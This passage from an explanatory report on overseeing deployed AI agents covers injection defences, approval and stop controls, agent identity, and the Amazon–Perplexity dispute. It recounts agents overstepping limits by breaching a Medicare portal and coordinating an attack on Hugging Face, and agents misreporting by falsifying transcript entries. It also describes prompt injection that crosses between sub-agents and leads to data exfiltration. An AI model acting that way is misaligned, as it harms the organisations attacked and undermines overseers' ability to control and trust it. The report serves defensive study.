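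The standard test for such defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, and 35 goals that an attacker might pursue through text the agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL did substantially better on it than defences that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's instructions after it. The researchers then built a version of CaMeL in which a main agent hands parts of each task to specialised sub-agents, and attacked each model 949 times in each configuration. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

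| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for almost all of the improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that better models will make CaMeL unnecessary, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. Other researchers who adapted their attacks to the target had some success against every frontier model they tested. CaMeL's main attraction is that it doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. The tests also left out the policies in step 4, so they show that CaMeL stops attackers from adding actions, but not how well it stops them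 from changing an account number.

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this with a request to send a colleague called Julie a summary of job applicants. The attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database. The main agent treats the database's contents as untrusted, but includes the summary in its request to a second agent, which sends messages. The second agent treats that request as its user's instruction, so its planning model reads the attacker's text and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

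Their solution, Multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The main agent can tell the messaging agent to "send the provided content to the recipient" and attach the summary as data that the second planning model never reads. The software rejects any instruction that includes text from a tool. Outside data can still affect which branch of a plan the agents follow. An email could make the clinic's agent choose one planned reply over another, but it can't add a new one.

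### What the separation costs

The planning model has to write its program without seeing the data, which isn't possible for every task. If a patient's email asks three unexpected questions, the clinic's agent cannot plan its answers until it has read them. Developers also have to document the exact format of every tool's results, because the model can't see those results when it writes the program.

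Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional work for several agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but only 0.85 for the strongest two. Better models seem to write better programs in advance, so these losses may keep shrinking. For now, an operator that adopts CaMeL has to accept that its agent will fail at a noticeable number of ordinary tasks.

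Two other systems from 2026 are meant to make this approach more practical. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the agent runs any of it. It turns the program into a map of every path the agent could take, then uses a mathematical tool called a model checker to test the map against rules about order and completion. CaMeL's own policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't express a rule such as "every patient whose appointment moves must eventually get a message". If CaMeLoT finds a path that breaks a rule, it describes the path to the planning model, which repairs the plan before the agent has done anything that would need to be undone. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because its map simplifies loops.

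*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) is less strict. It lets the agent plan as it goes, but first has an isolated model turn the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, the acceptable sources for details such as the recipient, and the number of uses. An ordinary program checks every call against the list. It would block a second payment to the clinic's supplier, because the request authorised only one. If the agent needs a step that the list omits, a separate model decides whether the task requires it. This helps when the agent has to act on instructions from outside, such as when it logs in to a website that emails a verification code.

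On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0% and lowered the task completion rate by only 2.0 percentage points. Li and colleagues measured its overhead at 1.63× on the part of the test they timed, compared with 12.95× for CaMeL. These comparisons come from ToolFence's developers. The model that approves extra steps in ToolFence could also make mistakes that CaMeL's design rules out. The clinic might still reasonably prefer ToolFence for an agent that mostly handles routine appointments.

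### Asking a person first

Human approval is for decisions that no rule can settle, such as whether to tell an anxious patient about a delay by text or by phone. It requires an attentive person who understands the task and can see what the action would do.

Users seem to have little attention to spare for permission prompts. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and in August 2026 put the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have reduced the number of prompts they see, either by bypassing permissions altogether or by clicking "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands.

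Anthropic tested attention to permission prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual, though knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the product that performed better, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Still, the gap is very large. The testers caught just six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

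People can still be useful reviewers, and they seem to think harder about a whole plan than about one command after another. The same users who refuse 3% of individual permission requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, although some of those rejections are surely about taste. The clinic's software could therefore show the receptionist a single list of six patients, new times and phone numbers, instead of asking her twelve separate questions. It should take these details from the tool calls because, as Feng and colleagues warn, an agent might subtly nudge the user towards approval.

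Anthropic's data from real use also favour auto mode, though less conclusively. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

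Experienced users tend to supervise agents rather than approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with safety. Users interrupted to add technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

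People also supervise agents less on complex tasks, where supervision might matter more. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks that outside developers gave Claude, but in only 67% on the most complex. Claude itself made the classifications behind these estimates, and Anthropic could not see any later reviews in customers' own systems.

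### Watching, pausing and stopping

Some agents continue working on sensitive sites, such as a bank's website or an email account, only under the user's direct supervision. OpenAI calls this watch mode. Feng and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents also stop taking their regular screenshots in this mode, so the provider collects less of what is on the page. Watch mode therefore gives the user more control and privacy, but it leaves investigators with fewer images if something goes wrong.

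Watch mode starts only if the software recognises a sensitive page. If it misses one, the user gets no protection, and if it is too cautious, the user has to watch routine work. Feng and colleagues compare the user to a driver with a self-driving system, who may keep both hands on the wheel without paying attention. A user who is watching is also too slow to stop quick actions such as the clinic's six messages.

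Pausing an agent keeps its place in the task so that it can continue later, while stopping it ends the run. Takeover lets the user complete the work directly. All three prevent the agent from taking further actions, but they are safe only if the software tracks what the agent is in the middle of doing. Feng and colleagues leave open whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish its current step.

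At the clinic, stopping immediately and finishing the current step can both cause harm. If the practice manager presses stop when the agent has moved all six appointments but sent only three messages, three patients will arrive on Thursday to find no doctor. If the agent has cancelled a patient's old appointment but not yet booked the new one, an immediate stop leaves her without an appointment, and another patient may take the slot. But if the agent is about to email the patient list to an attacker, finishing the current step would leak the list.

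The clinic can reduce this problem by grouping related actions into units. One unit could consist of booking the new slot, then cancelling the old one, then telling the patient. An ordinary stop would take effect between units, so each patient would have either the old appointment or the new one and would know which. An emergency stop would immediately withdraw the agent's credentials, and the receptionist would receive a list of unfinished units to resolve by hand.

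Software can trigger a stop too, when a monitor raises an alarm or when the agent's actions are repeatedly blocked. Claude Code's auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, it ends the run. This limit makes it harder for an agent to try different forbidden actions until one works. But it doesn't control what state the work is left in, so an unattended agent's units of work need to be arranged in advance.

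Claude also stops itself to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and that on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. These questions are useful because they can reveal uncertainty that nobody outside the model can see. Users still need a way to stop the agent, since the model may ask at the wrong moment or miss a problem.

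Sub-agents make stopping harder. If the clinic's main agent has given the six messages to a messaging agent, stopping the main agent may leave the messaging agent running. The software has to keep a list of every agent each task has started and send the stop command to all of them. It also has to cancel any work the agents have left with other companies, such as a payment scheduled for midnight.

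A sub-agent may also know too little to recognise that it should stop. It receives the main agent's instruction as though a user had written it, so the whole instruction looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check a task before a sub-agent receives it, when the classifier can still compare the task with the user's original request. The classifier also reviews the sub-agent's actions when it returns its results, in case an attack compromised the sub-agent during the task. If this review finds a problem, the main agent gets a warning, but this does not undo anything the sub-agent has already sent or deleted.

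### Undoing what the agent has done

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. It works best when the system keeps old versions and nobody outside it has relied on the new one. Auto mode lets Claude edit files in a project without consulting the classifier, partly because developers can review such edits in their version control software. The clinic's calendar could work the same way if the software records each appointment before moving it. Those records are additional copies of patient data, so keeping them reduces privacy to some extent.

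Before undoing an action, the software also has to check what has changed since. Moving Maria back to Thursday works only if no one else has taken her slot. Restoring the calendar also won't reverse changes the agent made to other settings during the run. In the AgentSpy tests, for example, some scripts planted the attacker's address in the project's settings, where it would remain.

Some actions can't be undone. The receptionist can send a correction to Martha Lindqvist, but Martha has already learned that another patient is seeing Dr Marsh. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but the sample contained almost a million calls, so that is about 8,000 actions. The figure also comes from a service where nearly half the activity was software engineering, in which old versions are usually easy to recover. An agent that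 mainly writes to patients and pays suppliers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

For these actions, a delay can partly replace an undo. The clinic's software could hold each approved text for two minutes and each payment until the end of the day, and a stop during that time would cancel them. Patients being moved to next week would hardly notice the delay, but the receptionist should be able to send urgent messages at once, such as one to a patient whose appointment is in ten minutes.

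## How can others tell which agent they are dealing with and who is responsible for it?

A laboratory that receives a booking from the clinic's agent can't see the clinic's controls or logs. It may want to know whether software made the booking, which software it was, and whom to call if something is wrong. An agent identifier, a mark or credential attached to what an agent sends out, can provide some of this information.

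### What an identifier tells others

Chan and colleagues describe three choices in designing an identifier. One is which outputs carry it. A text message could include a note that software wrote it, an image could have a watermark, and a request to another company's server could have an extra header (a labelled line of data sent with it). A determined user can easily remove some of these marks, such as watermarks. Chan and colleagues suggest that identification matters most for significant outputs, such as purchases. The clinic's agent could leave its internal notes unmarked but identify itself in a message to a patient.

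The designer also decides who can see the identifier. In a payment, it could be visible to the bank, the recipient, or both. Other agents may need to see it too, because some risks arise only when agents interact.

An identifier can point to one agent or show only that some agent was involved. The label "An automated assistant sent this message" lets the recipient know that no person wrote it, but it wouldn't help an investigator find one agent among thousands.

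A unique identifier can also lead to an agent card, a record of facts about the agent. The clinic's card might look like this:

| Part of the card | Possible contents | Who might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying system | The model, its safety test results and past incidents | The laboratory, to refuse agents that don't meet its security standards |
| This particular agent | Its tools, permissions and purpose, and whether a person or another agent started it | A regulator, to learn how clinics use agents |
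| People and companies involved | The clinic, the provider and the receptionist | An investigator, to decide whom to hold accountable |

Chan and colleagues warn that fuller cards are more intrusive, and recommend collecting more detail only where the risk is higher. For instance, the laboratory doesn't need the receptionist's name to book a blood test.

### A signed web request

Programs have long labelled their requests to websites with a user-agent string, a short text such as the name of a browser. Any program can send any label, so a website can't rely on it. A digital signature is much harder to fake. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024), in *HTTP Message Signatures*, the internet standard also known as RFC 9421, set out how to sign a web request. Suppose that Maria needs a blood test before her new appointment, and the clinic's agent books one through the laboratory's website:

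1. In advance, the clinic creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key under its own web address.
2. The agent's software prepares the booking and lists the parts of the request it will sign. These include the laboratory's web address and a digest of the contents, a short code that changes if the contents do. The software adds the time, an expiry time and the name of the key.
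3. The software writes out the listed parts in a fixed format and uses the private key to compute a signature for that text.
4. It sends the request with two extra headers, one for the list and one for the signature.
5. The laboratory's server looks up the public key, rebuilds the same text from the request it received, and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a signed part, the check fails.

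The signature protects only the parts on the list. If the software left out the digest, a compromised server between the clinic and the laboratory could change which test Maria gets without invalidating the signature. The standard also does not specify how the laboratory should find the clinic's key or decide whether to trust it. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for automated visitors to websites, makes keys easier to find by having signers publish them at a predictable address.

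The clinic's provider could sign requests instead, using one key for all its customers' agents. The laboratory would then know which provider to contact, but not which clinic.

### Acting on someone's behalf

A signature doesn't show whether anyone at the clinic asked for the blood test. Giving the agent the receptionist's password would be worse, because the laboratory couldn't tell her actions from the agent's. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that records the delegation. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use to let people sign in with another company's account.

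Their design uses three tokens, which are signed digital statements. One identifies the user and another describes the agent. The delegation token refers to both and sets the limits of the agent's authority. For Maria's blood test, it might say:

> The receptionist authorises office agent 7 to book one blood test for patient 2088 at this laboratory. This authority expires at 6 pm today.

The laboratory checks the signatures, confirms that the agent presenting the token is the one named in it, and checks that the booking is within the limits. It would refuse a second test or a booking at 7 pm. In a dispute, the clinic and the laboratory would both have evidence of who authorised the agent, for what and until when.

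Someone still has to turn the receptionist's request into these limits. South and colleagues want software to translate ordinary language into precise permissions that people can review.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

If the main agent leaves the booking to a sub-agent and shares its own credential, the sub-agent can do everything the main agent can, and the laboratory's records list the wrong agent. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

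The main agent could instead issue the sub-agent a narrower credential and attach it to the main agent's own. The laboratory would receive a chain in which the receptionist authorises the main agent to book blood tests, and the main agent authorises the sub-agent to book one for Maria. The laboratory would check each signature and refuse the booking if any link granted more authority than the one before. The chain should not include the names of the other five patients, since the laboratory does not need them.

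*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design by Prakash in which agents can add links to such a chain but not remove them. Checking a credential took 0.049 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The system rejected all 600 attempted attacks, though an attacker who studied the design might succeed.

Even a sound chain doesn't control what agents learn by combining their results. One sub-agent at the clinic might have permission to read patients' appointment times, and another to read test results with the times but not the names. An agent that receives both could work out whose results they are. Tallam cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into parts that are each harmless but together break security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

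Withdrawing authority from an agent is also hard because it works so quickly. If an agent makes *v* calls a second and its credential lasts *T* seconds without another check, it can make up to *v* × *T* calls after the clinic withdraws authority. At five calls a second and 60 seconds, that is 300 calls. Tallam points to work by Parakhin that limits the number of calls between checks instead. A limit of ten would allow at most ten unauthorised calls, however fast the agent worked. However, frequent checks reveal more about the agent's activity to whoever runs the checking service.

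The US standards body NIST is also working on agent identity. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments until April 2. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how organisations could identify agents, limit their authority and trace their actions, using existing standards such as OAuth where possible. It sets no requirements for products. NIST also launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative that month.

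### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed certain parts of a request, and that nobody has changed those parts since. It does not show whether the agent is behaving properly. If a planted instruction leads the clinic's agent to order twenty unnecessary blood tests, the software will sign the order as usual. A delegation token limited to one test would stop nineteen of them, but the laboratory would still accept the first.

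A thief who copied the private key could also produce valid signatures. A signature on an agent card proves only who vouched for the contents, not that they are accurate.

The laboratory can learn even less from a request without a signature, which could come from a person, an old program or an agent whose operator doesn't want to identify it. People can also run downloadable agents on their own machines, where no provider can add an identifier. Identification therefore works best when both sides want it. The laboratory wants to be paid and the clinic wants the test results, so both have a reason to cooperate.

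### What websites can link together

An identifier that lets an investigator follow an agent also lets other people follow it. How much this reveals depends on how many people share the identifier. If everyone at a clinic shares one identifier, a website learns fairly little about any single patient.

Suppose, though, that the clinic runs a separate copy of the agent for each patient, each with its own identifier. Maria's copy asks a pharmacy's website about an unusual heart drug, looks up a support group for her condition, and books a taxi from her home. Only the taxi company needs her name and address. But if all three websites use the same advertising company, that company can match the identifiers and infer that Maria probably has the condition.

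The clinic could avoid this by using a different pseudonym for each service:

pseudonym = F(secret key, agent number, website)

Here F is a keyed hash function, which turns its inputs into a code that outsiders can't trace back or match without the secret key. The pharmacy would always see the same code for Maria's agent, so it could recognise a returning visitor or block an abusive one. The taxi company would see a different code. OpenID Connect already supports pseudonyms of this kind. They wouldn't protect Maria's privacy, though, if her agent used its own signing key everywhere, because websites could match the key instead.

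An anonymous credential reveals even less. A health regulator could issue the clinic a credential stating that it is licensed. On each visit, the agent's software would use the credential to produce a new mathematical proof that a licensed clinic runs the agent. The pharmacy could check the proof with the regulator's public key, but couldn't tell which clinic was asking or whether two proofs came from the same one.

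| Identifier | What a website learns | Who can link Maria's activities | Who can trace a request to the person behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifier | This agent has visited before, here or elsewhere | Any websites that compare their records | The clinic, and possibly websites that combine enough data |
| Pseudonym for each service | This agent has visited this website before | Each website, but only for its own visits | The clinic, using its secret key and records |
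| Anonymous credential | An agent from a licensed clinic is visiting | No website, from the proof alone | Nobody, from the proof alone |

These protections cover only the identifier. Websites may still link visits through network addresses, timing or the content of the requests. An anonymous credential also protects its holder only if enough others hold the same kind. If the region has only one licensed heart clinic, proving that the agent comes from a licensed heart clinic reveals which clinic it is.

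Pseudonyms also don't hide Maria's activities from the company that runs her agent. In November 2026, two users brought a proposed class action against Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, they allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they turned off access to their browsing history. They say it also sent device and visitor identifiers that could link their browsing over time. No court has ruled on these allegations.

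### Tracing the user after harm

Suppose the agent orders an expensive test nobody wanted. If the clinic signed the order, the laboratory can contact the clinic, which can follow its trace back to the receptionist's request. If the provider signed it, the laboratory has to ask the provider, which can identify the clinic's account only if it kept the necessary records. A regulator could also use the identifier to find the agent card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

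An anonymous credential normally leaves no trail back to its holder. That is fine when a clinic's agent checks whether a drug is in stock, but a poor fit when it places an order. A designer can add a trail by attaching the clinic's identity in encrypted form and giving a chosen party the decryption key. Chan and colleagues suggest that access to identifying information could require a compelling need, a third-party adjudicator's approval, or both. If the provider alone held the key, it could identify the clinic at any time. If the key were split between the provider and an adjudicator, both would have to agree first.

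The clinic could reasonably use different identifiers for different tasks: anonymous credentials to look things up, pseudonyms for repeated dealings that don't require a name, and its own name for orders, payments and messages to patients.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Once an agent identifies itself, a website can block it. This is central to the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law.

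Amazon says that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a store's decision about whether to take part. Its spokesperson compares agents and stores to food delivery apps and restaurants (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also said in its lawsuit against Perplexity that the company's system posed security risks.

Perplexity likens the assistant to ordinary browser features that act for a user, such as address autofill. It also accuses Amazon of objecting to agents because they don't look at its advertising, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and other organisations joined in support of Perplexity, argues that anti-hacking law shouldn't give companies a veto over how people use publicly available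 web pages, and warns that this would undermine competition.

Amazon has a good argument for disclosure, since a store that can't recognise agents will find it harder to investigate their mistakes. But Perplexity had good reason to expect that Amazon would block its agent once it was disclosed. Better identifiers wouldn't resolve this, because the companies disagree about whether the store or the customer gets to decide if an agent can shop there. An anonymous credential could assure Amazon that a visiting agent came from an accountable company without naming Perplexity, but Amazon could still refuse every agent.

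In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on August 4. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the court considered Perplexity's Comet assistant a tool and held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, because only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions. Amazon had argued that these instructions made the assistant's actions Perplexity's own.

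The court ruled only on the meaning of "access" in the anti-hacking laws. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds for the assistant's actions, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman asks what this means legally for those users. A customer could be held responsible for an agent that didn't identify itself, even though Perplexity decided that it wouldn't.

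The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint and blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store. Constantin observes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, but Amazon blocked it anyway, so websites can sometimes detect agents that don't identify themselves.

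In the latest ruling, a federal judge in California cut some of Amazon's amended claims but allowed those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, December 1, 2026).

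## How much visibility and control do deployed agents provide?

A clinic that buys an agent gets whatever records and controls come with the product. To find out what products offer, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. The agents include ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers began with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose agents that were publicly available, could work with little supervision, and had attracted wide interest or came from a major developer. The entries cover public information up to December 31, 2025.

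### What the products document

Stop controls turned out to be fairly common, while sandboxes and ways to identify an agent were much rarer.

| Measure | Finding among the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Action traces | 10 provide detailed traces with visible reasoning; 6 show summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool calls |
| Usage monitoring | 12 offer none, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit |
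| Stop controls | 20 document a way to pause or stop the agent; 4 run autonomously with no documented way to stop them |
| Watch mode | 5 offer live supervision of critical actions |
| Sandboxing | 9 document a sandbox or virtual machine |
| Disclosure to people | 21 have no documented practice of revealing by default that they are AI |
| Identification to websites | 7 publish a stable label and network addresses; 6 present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser |
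| Signed requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

At least ten agents therefore have a documented stop control but no documented detailed trace. Users can stop these agents but may not see enough to know when they should.

How closely a person can follow an agent's work depends largely on the type of product. Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. The 12 chat agents mostly operate at levels 1 to 3. For example, the standard versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message.

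The five browser agents operate at levels 4 and 5. Some agents ask for approval only at risky steps, such as logging in or paying. Comet doesn't ask even then, according to Staufer and colleagues, and the user can't easily step in until it finishes.

The other 13 products are enterprise platforms, on which businesses build their own agents. An employee makes most of the decisions while designing the agent (levels 1 and 2), but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. Six of these products can start a task when triggered by an event, such as an incoming email, and finish it without human involvement. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but its automatically triggered agents can run without approval.

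The clinic's office agent would probably come from an enterprise platform. On some of these platforms, the customer's only options are to stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so the practice manager might have to halt every booking to stop one bad payment. The platforms also generally leave it to the customer to tell people that they are dealing with AI, so Maria Lindqvist may never find out if the clinic doesn't think to tell her.

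Enterprise platforms, whose agents people supervise least closely, also publish the least about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for published information on eight safety-related items per agent, such as guardrails, sandboxing and test results. They found none for 66% of the items for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. The browser figure covers only five products, so one company's disclosures could change it considerably. *Further Details*, on the AI Agent Index website, adds that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

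### Why "none found" doesn't mean "none"

Staufer and colleagues wrote "none" when they confirmed that a product lacked something, and "none found" when they could find no public information about it. They wrote "none found" for 227 of the 1,350 entries.

The counts of documented safeguards are best read as minimums, because a company can have a safeguard without describing it publicly. It may share the details only with customers, or publish them in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two the researchers covered. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents, so they neither confirmed nor denied most of the gaps.

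Missing information still matters to a buyer. If the clinic can't find out whether it can stop an agent, it can't include a stop button in its emergency plan. But the vendor may be able to answer in one email, so the clinic should ask before ruling out the product.

A documented safeguard may also not work. Staufer and colleagues tried some products through demos and accounts, but didn't test how the agents behaved. Some of their counts and categories are also inconsistent. For instance, they count four products with an agent-specific safety report in one passage, but only two in another. They also discuss Browser Use as a browser agent, while the AI Agent Index website lists it as an enterprise product. These inconsistencies don't affect the overall picture, but a difference of one or two products means little.

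The Index also describes products at one point in time, and at least one of the main products it covers has since changed. Claude Code now uses auto mode by default on several plans, and Codex has a similar option. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI recommends that customers use a mode in which another model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions. Buyers can use the Index to decide what to ask, then check the vendor's current documentation for the answers.

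### Three incidents in 2026

The Index excludes agents that companies use only internally, but such agents caused three of the year's best-known incidents. Unlike a list of features, these incidents show whether records led anyone to act in time.

The first incident took place at Meta in March. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that an engineer followed faulty guidance from an internal agent and made sensitive company and user data visible to employees who shouldn't have had access. Meta confirmed the incident, which lasted about two hours and set off a high-level internal alert.

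On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past the restrictions on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and reached files that weren't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the outside investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

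| | Meta's internal agent | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened and when | Data exposed for about two hours in March | Files accessed on June 18 | Agents online from July 8, break-in July 11–13 |
| When the company behind the agent noticed | An internal alert; the exposure ended after about two hours | Mid-August | Alert on July 19, connection to Hugging Face found on July 20 |
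| When the organisation affected learned of the agent's role | Meta was itself the organisation affected | Email sent September 10, read September 11 | July 20 |
| When the public learned | By March 26 | September 24 | Break-in on July 16, OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| Main holders of the records | Meta | OpenAI and the Australian government | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

Oversight of deployed agents can fail in three ways. There may be no record of what an agent did, nobody may look at the record, or somebody may notice a problem and not tell the people who need to act.

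### Nothing recorded

Missing records were not the main problem at Hugging Face. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The team estimates that it had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity there. In its own account, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reports that it separately recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions.

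The records had weaknesses. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate when each one happened. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. The falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot, but they show that an agent's transcript isn't always reliable. OpenAI didn't copy the message board until July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR considers it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but can't rule it out.

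Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that its agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The investigation used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

A complete log of the agent's actions at Meta might still have left out the most important event, the employee's change that exposed the data. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, the agent reportedly posted its advice on an internal forum without approval. Its log would then show a harmless-looking forum post, and the employee's change would appear in the records of Meta's other systems, if at all. Srikumar and Nguyen's short account of the incident omits the employee's change and describes the agent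 itself as exposing the data. An approval check on the post might have prevented the leak, but only if the reviewer knew enough to recognise bad advice.

It isn't clear whether the Australian government lacked records or didn't notice what was in them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

### Recorded but not noticed

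OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach for almost two months before anyone there noticed it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company says it found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face incident. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date as August 11, 54 days after the breach. The review shows how useful old logs can be, but it also suggests that OpenAI might never have looked at them without the Hugging Face incident.

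OpenAI was also slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. On July 16, Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected, even though the transcripts of the attack were already in OpenAI's systems.

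An alert finally came on July 19, about agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and its investigators had found one of OpenAI's server names. Neither company had been able to identify the connection from its own records before the two compared them.

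OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the attack. It had switched some of them off for the evaluation, to measure what the models could do without them. When it later ran its Codex review system on a set of the agents' transcripts, the system flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It also knew what to look for, as it did when it replayed the incident using new monitors. Still, the results suggest that the transcripts contained enough evidence to raise an alarm.

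### Noticed but not passed on

People at OpenAI had seen warning signs well before the attack. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using an unsanctioned message board and going online when it wasn't supposed to. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised against stopping it, saying there was no need. That was more a failure of judgement than of communication, since the people on duty knew what the agents were doing.

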